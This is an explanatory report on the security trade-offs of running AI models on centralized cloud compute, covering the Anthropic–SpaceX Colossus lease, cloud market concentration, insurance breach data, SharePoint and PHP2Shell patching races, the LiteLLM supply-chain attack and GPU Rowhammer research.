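# Centralizing AI Compute in the Cloud: Security Gains and the Single Point of Failure

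## What does it mean to centralize AI compute?

AI compute is the specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the networking, storage and power the chips need. The most capable models need far more compute than a personal computer has, so they run in data centers, industrial buildings that may hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and people use them over the internet. A handful of companies own most of those chips. They use some themselves and rent out the rest, often to the companies that develop the best-known models.

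A cloud provider rents out computing in data centers it runs, and a tenant is a customer whose work runs on the provider's machines. The largest general providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. When AI runs on these companies' machines, professional security teams guard it and governments know where to find it. But one fault, theft or bad decision can also affect many people at once. How far either point holds depends on what exactly is centralized, which we can see by following a single request.

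### The path of a request

Suppose an insurance clerk asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarize a medical claim. The clerk's laptop is the endpoint, the device at the user's end. The insurer should control it, because malicious software on the laptop could copy the claim before it is sent. The laptop encrypts the text and sends it over telecom companies' networks. Those companies can see roughly how much data is going where, but they cannot read it.

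The request reaches the model developer, usually through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program calls another. Anthropic's software decrypts the request, checks the insurer's account and usage limits, and can screen the text for signs of misuse. The developer decides at this stage who may use the model and which records to keep.

Next the request goes to a server whose chips hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The chips then run inference, which SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the rocket company's 2026 share prospectus, defines as a trained model generating output from new input. They produce the answer piece by piece, and the developer may screen it again before it travels back to the laptop encrypted.

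The cloud provider supplies the servers and power that the developer's software runs on. It also runs the control plane, the systems for identity, configuration and administration that govern every tenant. An administrator with enough rights there can stop machines, install software or change who has access. The clerk's text is also normally unencrypted in memory while the chips process it, so the provider can technically read it unless the servers use confidential computing, hardware that seals data off from the machine's operator.

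The provider also has to isolate its tenants, meaning it must stop each one from reading or changing another's data. For a small customer, isolation usually means software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. A very large tenant may rent whole servers or a whole building, which separates it from other tenants but not from the provider.

The hyperscalers offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their own APIs, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI. An insurer that buys Claude this way has its account with the cloud provider, which handles the login as well as the hardware.

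### On-premises servers, laptops and mixtures

The insurer could instead buy its own servers and run a model on-premises. It would control the machines, administrator accounts and logs, but would have to find staff to maintain them. Many organizations still do this. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by Roy Illsley of the research firm Omdia that cloud and on-premises computing each accounted for 36% of all workloads in 2025. Those figures cover every kind of computing, including payroll and databases, so they are a poor guide to where AI runs.

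If the insurer wants to run a model itself, it needs the weights. The simplest source is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Smaller open-weight models fit on an endpoint. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in November about running Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

The largest models stay in data centers partly because of how much memory they need. A model with 27 billion weights, at one byte each, takes 27 gigabytes, or half that if the weights are rounded more coarsely, and a good laptop can run it. SpaceX expects its next models to grow toward several trillion weights. Just storing two trillion weights at one byte each would take 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 Nvidia H100s, a common data center chip with 80 gigabytes. Few insurers would want to buy such a machine and leave it idle overnight,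 but a provider can keep it busy by sharing it among thousands of users.

Systems often combine local and centralized compute. A phone may handle simple requests with a small model and send the hard ones to a data center. A firm may keep medical files on its own servers and send only harmless text outside. The word "centralized" is too coarse to describe some arrangements. For example, a firm that runs an open-weight model on rented chips doesn't depend on any one model developer, but it does depend on a cloud provider.

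### Layers of centralization

AI compute can be centralized at five or more layers, and a system can be dispersed at one layer but concentrated at another. Claude is a useful example because Anthropic has published a lot about where it runs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists, in addition to the SpaceX deal, agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and 5 gigawatts with Google and the chip company Broadcom, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, and a $50 billion investment with the neocloud Fluidstack.

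| Layer | Who holds it in Claude's case | What one failure there could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Many sites, one of them SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis | The work at that site |
| Provider | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | Every tenant under the same control plane |
| Chip maker | Nvidia, Google and Amazon | Every machine with the flawed design |
| Model developer | Anthropic alone | Every user of Claude, on any cloud |
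| Legal jurisdiction | Mainly the United States, with some capacity in Europe and Asia | Every company that must obey the order |

Claude is fairly dispersed at the layers in the upper rows of the table. If one provider fails, Anthropic has others, though moving work between different kinds of chips takes effort and the other providers may not have spare capacity. Having several providers doesn't give the same protection at the developer's layer, since a faulty update from Anthropic could reach users through all of them.

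Jurisdiction is the easiest layer to misjudge. Anthropic has said that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to satisfy local rules, and its deal with Amazon includes capacity in Europe and Asia. But an American company that owns a data center in Frankfurt must answer to two governments for it. Epoch AI's ownership estimates count chips by the company that owns them, so they don't show where the chips are located.

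### The rental of Colossus 1

SpaceX acquired the Colossus data centers and Grok, a model that competes with Claude, when it bought the AI company xAI in February 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. If each chip at Colossus 1 counts as one H100, a crude assumption because the site mixes several generations, the lease added a little under a fifth to that total.

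The contract gives Anthropic access to both Colossus and Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison quotes. Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the time of the filing, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic's model and SpaceX's competing one therefore both depend on SpaceX's data centers. Google, which competes with both companies, is also a tenant. The financial journalist 卜, citing Reuters in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, put Google's rent at $920 million a month from October.

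Either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice, which is not long to replace a data center. 卜 also reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the company might need the capacity back if computing became very scarce. But SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by ending the agreement. Three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate come to $3.75 billion, about half of the $7.56 billion in revenue that Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported for SpaceX's AI segment in the third quarter of 2026.

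Accounts differ on why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes a post in which Musk wrote that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus II. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a less flattering Bloomberg report that engineers had run into delays when they tried to link Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than ten miles away, and that aging network equipment and mismatched chips had made things worse. Both accounts may be true, but the second suggests a physical reason to concentrate compute. When many chips train a large model together, they must constantly exchange results, and the slowest link holds up the rest. Answering customers' questions is easier to spread out, since each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model.

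Anthropic may eventually depend less on the companies that rent it compute. Its share prospectus includes plans to set up data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That would put two of the table's layers, provider and developer, in one company.

### How concentrated the market is

Two different measures of centralization are in common use. One is each company's share of business spending on cloud infrastructure, which the market research firm Synergy Research Group tracks. In the third quarter of 2026, businesses spent $168 billion, 55% more than a year before. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's shares as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, or 61% together. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave 2% each.

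A year earlier the combined share of the top three was 63%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), after two years of slow increase. All these shares are rounded, and rounding alone could explain much of the two-point drop, so the drop is weak evidence that the market is starting to disperse. The ranking also doesn't measure who owns the hardware. Anthropic sells a cloud service but owns very little of the hardware behind it, and a dollar that a customer pays to Anthropic counts toward Anthropic's share even if the work runs on Amazon's machines.

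The other measure is who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* found that Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures. They compare chips by theoretical peak speed, miss some owners, and exclude chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. The eight-point rise is probably real, but the estimates aren't precise to the percentage point.

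A company can also own chips without running a public cloud. Meta, one of the five, has no cloud business and rents compute from Google and CoreWeave on top of what it owns. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, who may not know that another company owns the machines they are using. Epoch AI thinks the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

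About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. According to Nvidia's disclosures, which Epoch AI uses in its method, four or five customers account for roughly half of the company's data center revenue. Although the hyperscalers compete for tenants, a serious flaw in Nvidia's hardware would affect most of them.

### Four meanings of "secure"

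People who ask whether central compute is more secure may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that secrets are protected. An AI service holds at least two, the clerk's medical claim and the developer's weights. Moving the model onto the clerk's laptop protects the claim from the cloud provider, but it also puts the weights on the laptop. With an open-weight model that does no harm, since the weights are already public. With a model like Claude, it would give the developer's main secret to every customer. Renting compute carries a milder form of the same risk. Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve its subscribers, which requires working copies of Claude's weights on a competitor's premises.

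Security may mean that nobody tampers with the system. An intruder who alters a model, or the software around it, can change its answers without stealing anything. A central provider can quickly repair a flaw on all its machines, whereas thousands of separate owners will each repair it on their own schedules. A malicious update would spread through the same central channel just as quickly.

Or they may mean that the service stays up. In September 2026, SpaceX's AI division apologized for an outage that hit Grok and other "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). A model running on a laptop would have kept working, but a laptop has no spare to take over when it breaks, and a data center usually has many.

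The last meaning is that control stays in the right hands, but it is hard to say whose hands those are. A provider can cut off a criminal who rents its chips, and a government can inspect a provider, but neither can recall an open-weight model from the laptops that hold it. A provider can also cut off a competitor or a dissident as easily as a criminal. SpaceX's right to end Anthropic's lease is an ordinary commercial term, and it gives one AI developer some control over how much computing another has.

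The answer may differ for each of the four, even for the same customer. A hospital that moves its AI from neglected servers in the basement to a hyperscaler may well make its patients' records safer from thieves. The same move could put those records within reach of a foreign court, and a failure outside the hospital could leave doctors without the system.

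## Are provider-run systems breached less often?

Small and mid-sized organizations are probably breached less often on provider-run systems than on systems they run themselves. The evidence is indirect because no one has randomly assigned companies to run their own servers or rent them and then compared breach rates. The best substitutes are insurance claims and a few cases in which attackers targeted software that has both customer-run and provider-run versions.

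Most of this evidence concerns office and web software, but it is still relevant to AI because a server that runs a model also runs an operating system, a login service and usually some web software. An intruder who gets in through any of these may be able to reach the model and whatever people have sent it.

### Insurance claims

Insurers hear about many break-ins that the victims never announce. At-Bay sells cyber insurance and security services, mostly to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) covers claims since 2021. The data span more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one company insured for one year) and, according to an At-Bay press release (2026), more than 6,500 claims.

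In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt or steal a company's files and demand payment. Among 2025 ransomware claims with a known entry point, At-Bay traced 73% to a virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees log in to the company's network remotely. The share was 66% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. An on-premises VPN typically runs on a device that must be reachable from the open internet, and the company that owns the device has to install its security updates.

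One criminal group, Akira, was behind more than 40% of the year's ransomware claims. From July it concentrated on companies with SonicWall VPN devices. At-Bay's analysts think the group chose its victims by their equipment rather than by size or industry. Many of the attacks went from entry to encryption within hours or even minutes, and two thirds took place at night or on a weekend.

The 73% figure doesn't measure how dangerous VPNs are, because it also depends on how many companies have them. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* is more useful because it compares companies with different equipment. Companies with on-premises VPNs from Cisco or Citrix were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with no VPN that At-Bay could detect. Companies with other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely.

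Those ratios probably overstate what a company gains by moving to the cloud. The comparison group may include firms that need no remote access, and such firms differ from VPN owners in many ways, most obviously in size. In 2024, At-Bay's clients with revenue of $100 million to $500 million filed ransomware claims more than five times as often as those with revenue under $25 million, and larger firms are presumably also more likely to own a VPN. At-Bay mentions no adjustment for size in its summary of the ranking, so part of the 3.7 could be due to firm size. Companies that have replaced their VPN with a cloud service may also be more careful in general.

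At-Bay also has something to sell. It recommends cloud-based remote access, arguing that central patching leaves no one behind on updates, but it also recommends its own round-the-clock monitoring service and reports that no customer of that service filed an Akira claim in 2025. However, At-Bay pays for its clients' losses, so it has good reason to find out which equipment causes them.

The monitoring results suggest that a server's location may matter less than whether anyone is watching it. All the companies that escaped encryption when Akira attacked them had people monitoring their systems day and night. Good detection software alone was not enough, since 60% of Akira's victims had it. A company with twelve employees can't staff its systems around the clock as a large cloud provider does, but it can hire a service to monitor its own servers.

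Who runs the server makes little difference to the most common kind of claim. In 2025, 52% of At-Bay's claims began with an email, often a convincing message about an invoice or a wire transfer, and patching software does not stop an employee from believing it. These frauds cost $123,000 on average, compared with $508,000 for ransomware. Email claims also vary by cloud provider. In the 2025 ranking, Google Workspace customers filed them 29% less often than average and Microsoft 365 customers 13% more often. Even among Google's customers, the rate of claims tripled within a year.

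### Two versions of SharePoint

SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, allows a cleaner comparison. Organizations can run SharePoint Server on their own machines or pay for SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs. Microsoft develops both, so differences between software makers don't affect the comparison.

According to CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, attackers in July 2025 exploited flaws in SharePoint Server that let them read an organization's documents and run code without logging in. Microsoft confirmed in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that the flaws affected only the on-premises product, not SharePoint Online.

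The attackers stayed ahead of the patches for about two weeks. Researchers had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in May, and Microsoft released fixes on July 8, according to SecurityWeek's *ToolShell Attacks Hit 400+ SharePoint Servers, US Government Victims Named*. Microsoft later found attacks dating from July 7. Attackers bypassed the first fixes, and Microsoft didn't have new ones out for every supported version until July 21.

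Eye Security, the Dutch company that discovered the attacks, scanned 27,000 SharePoint servers and found 396 compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally*. That is about 1.5%, a low share for such a serious flaw. The compromised systems belonged to at least 145 organizations in 41 countries. Eye Security thought the attackers had picked targets for their intelligence value, and government bodies accounted for 30% of the infections. Another 9% were at software-as-a-service companies, so even firms that run software for others had vulnerable servers of their own.

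One of the victims, the US Department of Energy, had already moved most of its work to the cloud. The department, which includes the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told Reuters that the attack had affected very few of its systems. In the statement, which The Jerusalem Post carried, it credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud and its "very capable cybersecurity systems". The department was assessing itself, but its account fits the technical facts.

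Besides installing the patch, owners of the affected servers had to turn on a malware scanning feature, replace each server's cryptographic keys and restart its web service. An intruder who had copied the old keys might otherwise use them to return. Microsoft advised customers who could not turn on the scanning to consider disconnecting the server from the internet until they had patched it. Each organization had to find someone to do this work, possibly on a server it had mostly forgotten about. If the flaw had been in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's engineers could have made the repairs for everyone.

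All 145 organizations in the July 2025 event were breached through the same group of flaws, so they are closer to one observation than to 145. But attackers have found more flaws in SharePoint Server since then. SC Media's *Actively exploited SharePoint spoofing bug continues to threaten over 1,300 instances* reports that in April 2026, a week after Microsoft fixed a flaw that attackers were already using, more than 1,300 servers on the open internet were still vulnerable and owners had patched fewer than 200. On July 1, CISA confirmed attacks through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in May. Collab365's *US government warns that attackers are already exploiting a SharePoint Server flaw* notes that SharePoint Online was again unaffected. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58644* (2026) describes two more flaws that attackers were exploiting later that month.

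The larger problem with the comparison is that outsiders can scan on-premises servers and count the infected ones, but they cannot inspect SharePoint Online from the inside. If Microsoft finds a flaw there and fixes it before anyone uses it, the public may never hear of it. If attackers do get in, the public mostly depends on Microsoft or its customers to notice and disclose it. The record for provider-run software may therefore look better than it is, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

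Microsoft also gains when customers move, because the online version brings in more revenue, as ProPublica pointed out. Microsoft ended support for SharePoint Server 2016 and 2019 on July 14, 2026, according to a reminder NHS England sent its organizations. On the same day, Microsoft released patches for the two flaws that Rapid7 describes. A newer on-premises edition still gets updates. Some of the danger of staying on-premises therefore comes from the vendor's decision about which versions to maintain, and would exist wherever the server was located.

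### The race to patch

A provider's ability to patch all its machines at once matters most just after a software maker publishes a fix, because attackers can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw and scan the internet for unpatched machines. A provider can sometimes finish patching within hours.

Even a response within hours may be too slow. WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, released an urgent fix on July 17, 2026. The security company Patchstack saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to Fusioned, a web hosting company. Within about 12 hours, the security software on Fusioned's servers received rules to block the attack. The rules arrived too late to stop the earliest attempts but, by Fusioned's own account, before the main wave.

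Central patching doesn't require central hosting, though. According to InstaWP, another company in the hosting business, WordPress forced the same update onto many websites that their owners run themselves. The update didn't reach sites whose owners had switched off automatic updates. Software for running AI locally could update itself in the same way. The owner would keep the machine but would have to trust the software maker with the power to change what runs on it.

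Attackers can also start before a patch exists. The programming language PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers prepared emergency fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Wiz, a security company, helped disclose the flaws. Its researchers thought the most capable AI models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

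The maintainers had scheduled the patch for release at 14:00 UTC on October 21. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects accounts from companies that were watching for attacks. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on October 17, and more came from about 02:00 UTC on the day of the release, apparently from several different attackers. Before the patch came out, some website owners changed settings to lower the risk, and others, including the Dutch national cybersecurity center, took their sites offline.

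The web host DreamHost applied the fixes across its whole network once they were released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that mass activity began soon after the release and that many other servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The maintainers had issued fixes only for four recent versions, so servers on older ones often needed a full upgrade, which can break a website.

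Researchers could confirm little damage. By October 26 one research group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to favor the attack. Tsai later quoted a report by the security company Dream about an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Tsai also relayed the explanation that the numbers were low because the attack is unreliable on busy websites. The security company Trail of Bits has since said it built a version that works on ordinary configurations, and has kept it private.

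Fast patching may not fully explain this outcome, because the attack was unreliable and that may have protected slow owners too. The episode is better evidence of how little time owners may have to patch. If AI makes it easier to turn an old bug into an attack, an owner who used to have weeks to install a patch may have only hours, and few small organizations can work that fast. Providers can patch faster on average, but they too had nothing to install between October 17 and October 21.

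One missed flaw in shared hosting can expose many customers at once. Web hosts use a program called cPanel to manage many customers' sites on one server. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) describes a flaw that gave attackers the server owner's powers over every account on a shared server, which may hold hundreds. A customer could have lost their website even if they had maintained it well.

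### Stolen keys

Cloud services let in anyone who presents a valid password or API key, and tenants often keep these credentials on their own laptops and servers. An attacker who steals one from a tenant can get that tenant's files without exploiting a software flaw, even if the provider guards its data center very well.

An attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how this can happen with AI software. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that lets an organization's other software use models from many developers through a single interface, so it handles the organization's keys for those developers' services. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post.

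On March 24, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. Organizations that installed them as a routine update ran the attackers' code. This is called a supply-chain attack because the attackers reach their victims through software the victims already trust. Willison traced the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. That compromise probably gave the attackers the password they needed to publish.

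The altered versions copied AI service keys, credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, database passwords and more. They were available for a little over five hours, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that people noticed the malicious code because a bug in it crashed the machines it ran on. Without that bug, the altered versions might have stayed up longer.

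The attack may have put at risk the credentials of over 2,500 organizations, along with those stored in hundreds of thousands of automated systems for building and testing software, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). The number of accounts that thieves entered could be much smaller, but that number could still be growing. G DATA's *Supply chain attack on AI infrastructure* (2026) warned in August that thieves may wait before they use a stolen key, so a customer who never replaced one could still be at risk months later.

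The attack did not affect LiteLLM Cloud, the provider-run version of LiteLLM. Unlike in the SharePoint case, it also did not affect customers who ran the official packaged version on their own machines. Integrity360 attributes this to the developers having pinned both versions to fixed, safe releases of the code they depend on, instead of always fetching the newest. Any organization can do the same wherever its software runs, though a provider may be more likely to do it.

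Breach statistics are hard to interpret because the same breach can be classified in different ways. Suppose a thief takes an insurer's Amazon key from a programmer's laptop and later uses it to copy medical claims from Amazon's storage, while Amazon's systems work as designed. This is a cloud breach if we classify it by where the data was, but an endpoint breach if we classify it by where the thief got in. A report that uses the first method will make the cloud look worse than one that uses the second, even if both analyze the same breaches.

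Attackers can also use large cloud services to disguise malicious links. From September 2025 to March 2026, At-Bay's analysts reviewed more than a million email security alerts. Of the alerts that involved a misused legitimate service, 69% were associated with links through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Employees tend to trust such links and email filters tend to let them through, but the links can lead to pages that steal passwords. As more organizations rely on the same few services, fake login pages for those services look more natural.

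Many organizations link their on-premises SharePoint servers to their cloud accounts, which can be done with keys, so that employees can use both. Collab365 warned that an attacker who takes over such a server may be able to use the link to get further. A company that has moved most of its files to the cloud but left one old server connected may have kept much of its former risk.

### Who looks after what

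The provider doesn't maintain everything on a machine it rents out. The table shows how the insurer in the earlier example and its provider would usually divide the work.

| Arrangement | Who maintains the hardware | Who patches the operating system and model software | Who manages accounts and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's API | Cloud provider | Anthropic and the cloud provider | The insurer, for its own staff and keys |
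| Open-weight model on a rented virtual server | Cloud provider | The insurer | The insurer |
| Open-weight model on the insurer's own server | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |

The security gain from faster patching is largest in the first row. In the second row, the insurer has moved its model to the cloud but still does most of the work itself. A rented server running an outdated version of PHP is as vulnerable as the same server in the insurer's basement.

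The insurer is responsible for permissions in every row. It might make a storage folder public by mistake, leave a former contractor's account open, or let anyone on the internet send requests to its model without a password. None of these is a flaw in the provider's software, and the provider may not be able to tell a mistake from a choice, since some customers do want public folders. A provider can set safer defaults and warn customers about risky settings. But cloud services are usually reachable from anywhere, so a wrong setting can expose data to the whole internet, while the same mistake on an office server may stay hidden behind the firewall unless an intruder gets past it.

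### How far this applies to AI run locally

LiteLLM is the only case here that involves AI software, and in that case the attackers wanted keys rather than models. At-Bay's figures don't separate AI servers from other machines. How far this evidence applies to local AI depends on how closely local systems resemble the ones attackers broke into.

A model server that an organization runs for its employees is quite similar to an on-premises SharePoint server. It accepts requests over a network, people send it confidential documents, and its owner has to install the patches. If it is reachable from the internet, attackers can find it by scanning, just as Akira found SonicWall devices. An organization that struggled to patch SharePoint within a week will probably struggle to patch its model server too, particularly if the employee who set it up has left.

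Internet scanners can't find a model that runs on one person's laptop and accepts no outside connections, so the VPN ratios are weak evidence about its risk of being breached. An intruder would first have to get onto the laptop by some other route, and could then read the user's files whether or not the laptop had a model on it.

The risk grows when the local model is part of an agent, a program that can open files and run commands for its user. If the agent can reach the user's passwords and cloud keys, an attacker has a second way to steal them, by tricking or altering the agent. Running the model in a data center instead of on the laptop makes little difference to this risk, because an agent that uses Claude over the internet but opens files and runs commands on the laptop can expose the same keys. Keeping the agent in a restricted environment with few permissions would help more than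 moving the model.

### Common breaches and rare ones

In 2025, 14% of At-Bay's claims started with an incident at a client's vendor or customer, and At-Bay describes these as almost impossible for the client to prevent. One event at a widely used supplier can change a whole year's figures. Claims from ransomware attacks on vendors and customers fell sharply in 2025, and At-Bay says this was because nothing happened on the scale of the 2023 mass attack on companies that used the file transfer program MOVEit or the 2024 attack on CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers.

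A small company can therefore get a fairly good estimate of its chance of losing files to a group like Akira from five years of claims. The evidence on that risk favors a competent provider, although an organization that patches quickly and keeps its servers off the open internet would gain less from moving. The same claims are of little help in estimating the chance that someone breaks into a hyperscaler's control plane and reaches thousands of tenants. A hospital that moved to a hyperscaler would probably see no such breach in ten years, whether the yearly chance was one in fifty or one in five thousand.

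## Can one customer attack another through shared hardware?

Yes, but every publicly known attack that relies on a hardware flaw was a demonstration by researchers. They have ruined AI models, copied keys and weights, and taken over whole machines, mostly on hardware they controlled. For now, ordinary mistakes in how AI clouds separate their customers are probably the bigger risk, since some take little skill to exploit.

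An insurer that runs its own server doesn't share it with other companies. If it moves to a cloud provider, it may get faster patching, but it may also share hardware with customers it can't choose or vet.

### What tenants share

Providers run several customers' workloads on one physical server, the host, to keep it busy. They usually separate the customers with virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

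Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a server normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to the hardware. A single kernel flaw can expose all of them. Many providers run containers inside virtual machines so that an intruder has to get through both.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products that AI developers use to confine untrusted code. It found clear architectural differences between three types of sandbox (small virtual machines, containers and software that imitates an operating system kernel), but not between products of the same type. A customer may learn more by asking which type a provider uses than by comparing brands.

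Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and tenants can share these too. With time-slicing, tenants take turns on the chip, and their data sit in its memory at the same time. Partitioning, which Nvidia offers as Multi-Instance GPU, gives each tenant a fixed part of the chip's processors and memory. A tenant can also rent one whole GPU in a server whose other GPUs go to other customers, or rent the whole server. Tenants still share some hardware in all of these arrangements.

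| Arrangement | What tenants still share |
|---|---|
| Containers on one server | The kernel, the processor and the memory |
| Virtual machines on one server | The host's kernel, the processor and the memory chips |
| Time-sliced GPU | The whole GPU, including its memory |
| Partitioned GPU | Some circuits outside the partitions |
| One GPU each in the same server | The host's memory and the circuits that control it |
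| One server each | The network, storage and management systems |

### Early attacks on shared processors

In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues showed in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* that an attacker could place a virtual machine on the same physical server as a chosen company's in Amazon's cloud. Renting a few dollars' worth of virtual machines gave them a 40% chance of doing so. They could then estimate how much traffic the target was handling by timing their own use of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the chip share. A leak like this, through timing, power use or another by-product of computing, is called a side channel, and it can occur even if the target's software has no bugs.

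The leaks looked much more serious after January 2018, when researchers at Google and several universities published the Spectre attack. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and working ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work stay in the cache, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct secret data from them. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, so nearly every cloud had the flaw at once. Software updates reduced the danger but slowed some programs.

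Both attacks concerned ordinary processors. Researchers took longer to reach GPUs, partly because Nvidia publishes little about how its chips arrange their memory.

### Damage from a single bit

Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in a neighboring row. A program can use it to change data it has no permission to access. Researchers had known of the fault in ordinary computer memory for about a decade when *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out.

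The attack produced only eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image recognition models by 56% to 80%. One flip can do this much damage because some bits in a weight set its scale. In the 16-bit format attacked, flipping the highest of these bits can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655, and the error spreads through the rest of the model's computation.

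The attack required the attacker and the victim to share the GPU closely enough for their data to lie in the same memory bank, as can happen with time-slicing. It also required the card's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, to be off.

The same group then went from damaging data to reading it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted a GPU's records of which program may use which part of its memory. That let an ordinary program on an A6000 read and change the memory of other programs taking turns on the card. They copied secret keys from one of Nvidia's cryptography libraries and weights from a language model. They also altered code that many AI models share, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

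GPUBreach, which can take over a machine, again required error correction to be off. That condition is realistic, since the researchers found two unnamed cloud services that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. They reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty.

The takeover didn't require a second tenant. The researchers gained full administrator control of the host computer from its GPU, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can access. Two other groups published similar takeovers in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, but those needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in the computer's startup settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

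A personal workstation can therefore be vulnerable too. But the attacker must already be running a program on it, and such a program can often read the user's files without Rowhammer. Rowhammer is more useful to an attacker on a university's shared GPU server, where it could turn access to one student's account into access to everyone else's.

### Error correction and server chips

Nvidia's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits with each small block of data so the GPU can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two. With only a few flips on a card, two would almost never land in the same block, and error correction worked against both GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

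Error correction stopped being enough in 2026. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card with error correction off, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block.

Two bit flips crash the GPU. On an A6000 with error correction on, these crashes happened about once an hour, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. A hostile tenant on a time-shared card could repeatedly take its neighbors offline. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the card also reports itself as defective, so the provider may have to replace it.

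Three flips in a block can be worse, because the GPU may "repair" the data incorrectly and carry on. The researchers used such an error to gain administrator control of the host, again with the IOMMU on. The final attack took less than two minutes, but finding usable weak spots on the card took about four days. Weak spots differ from card to card, so a tenant who got a different card with each rental would presumably have to repeat the search. The researchers also ran the experiment on their own machine, which had no other tenants.

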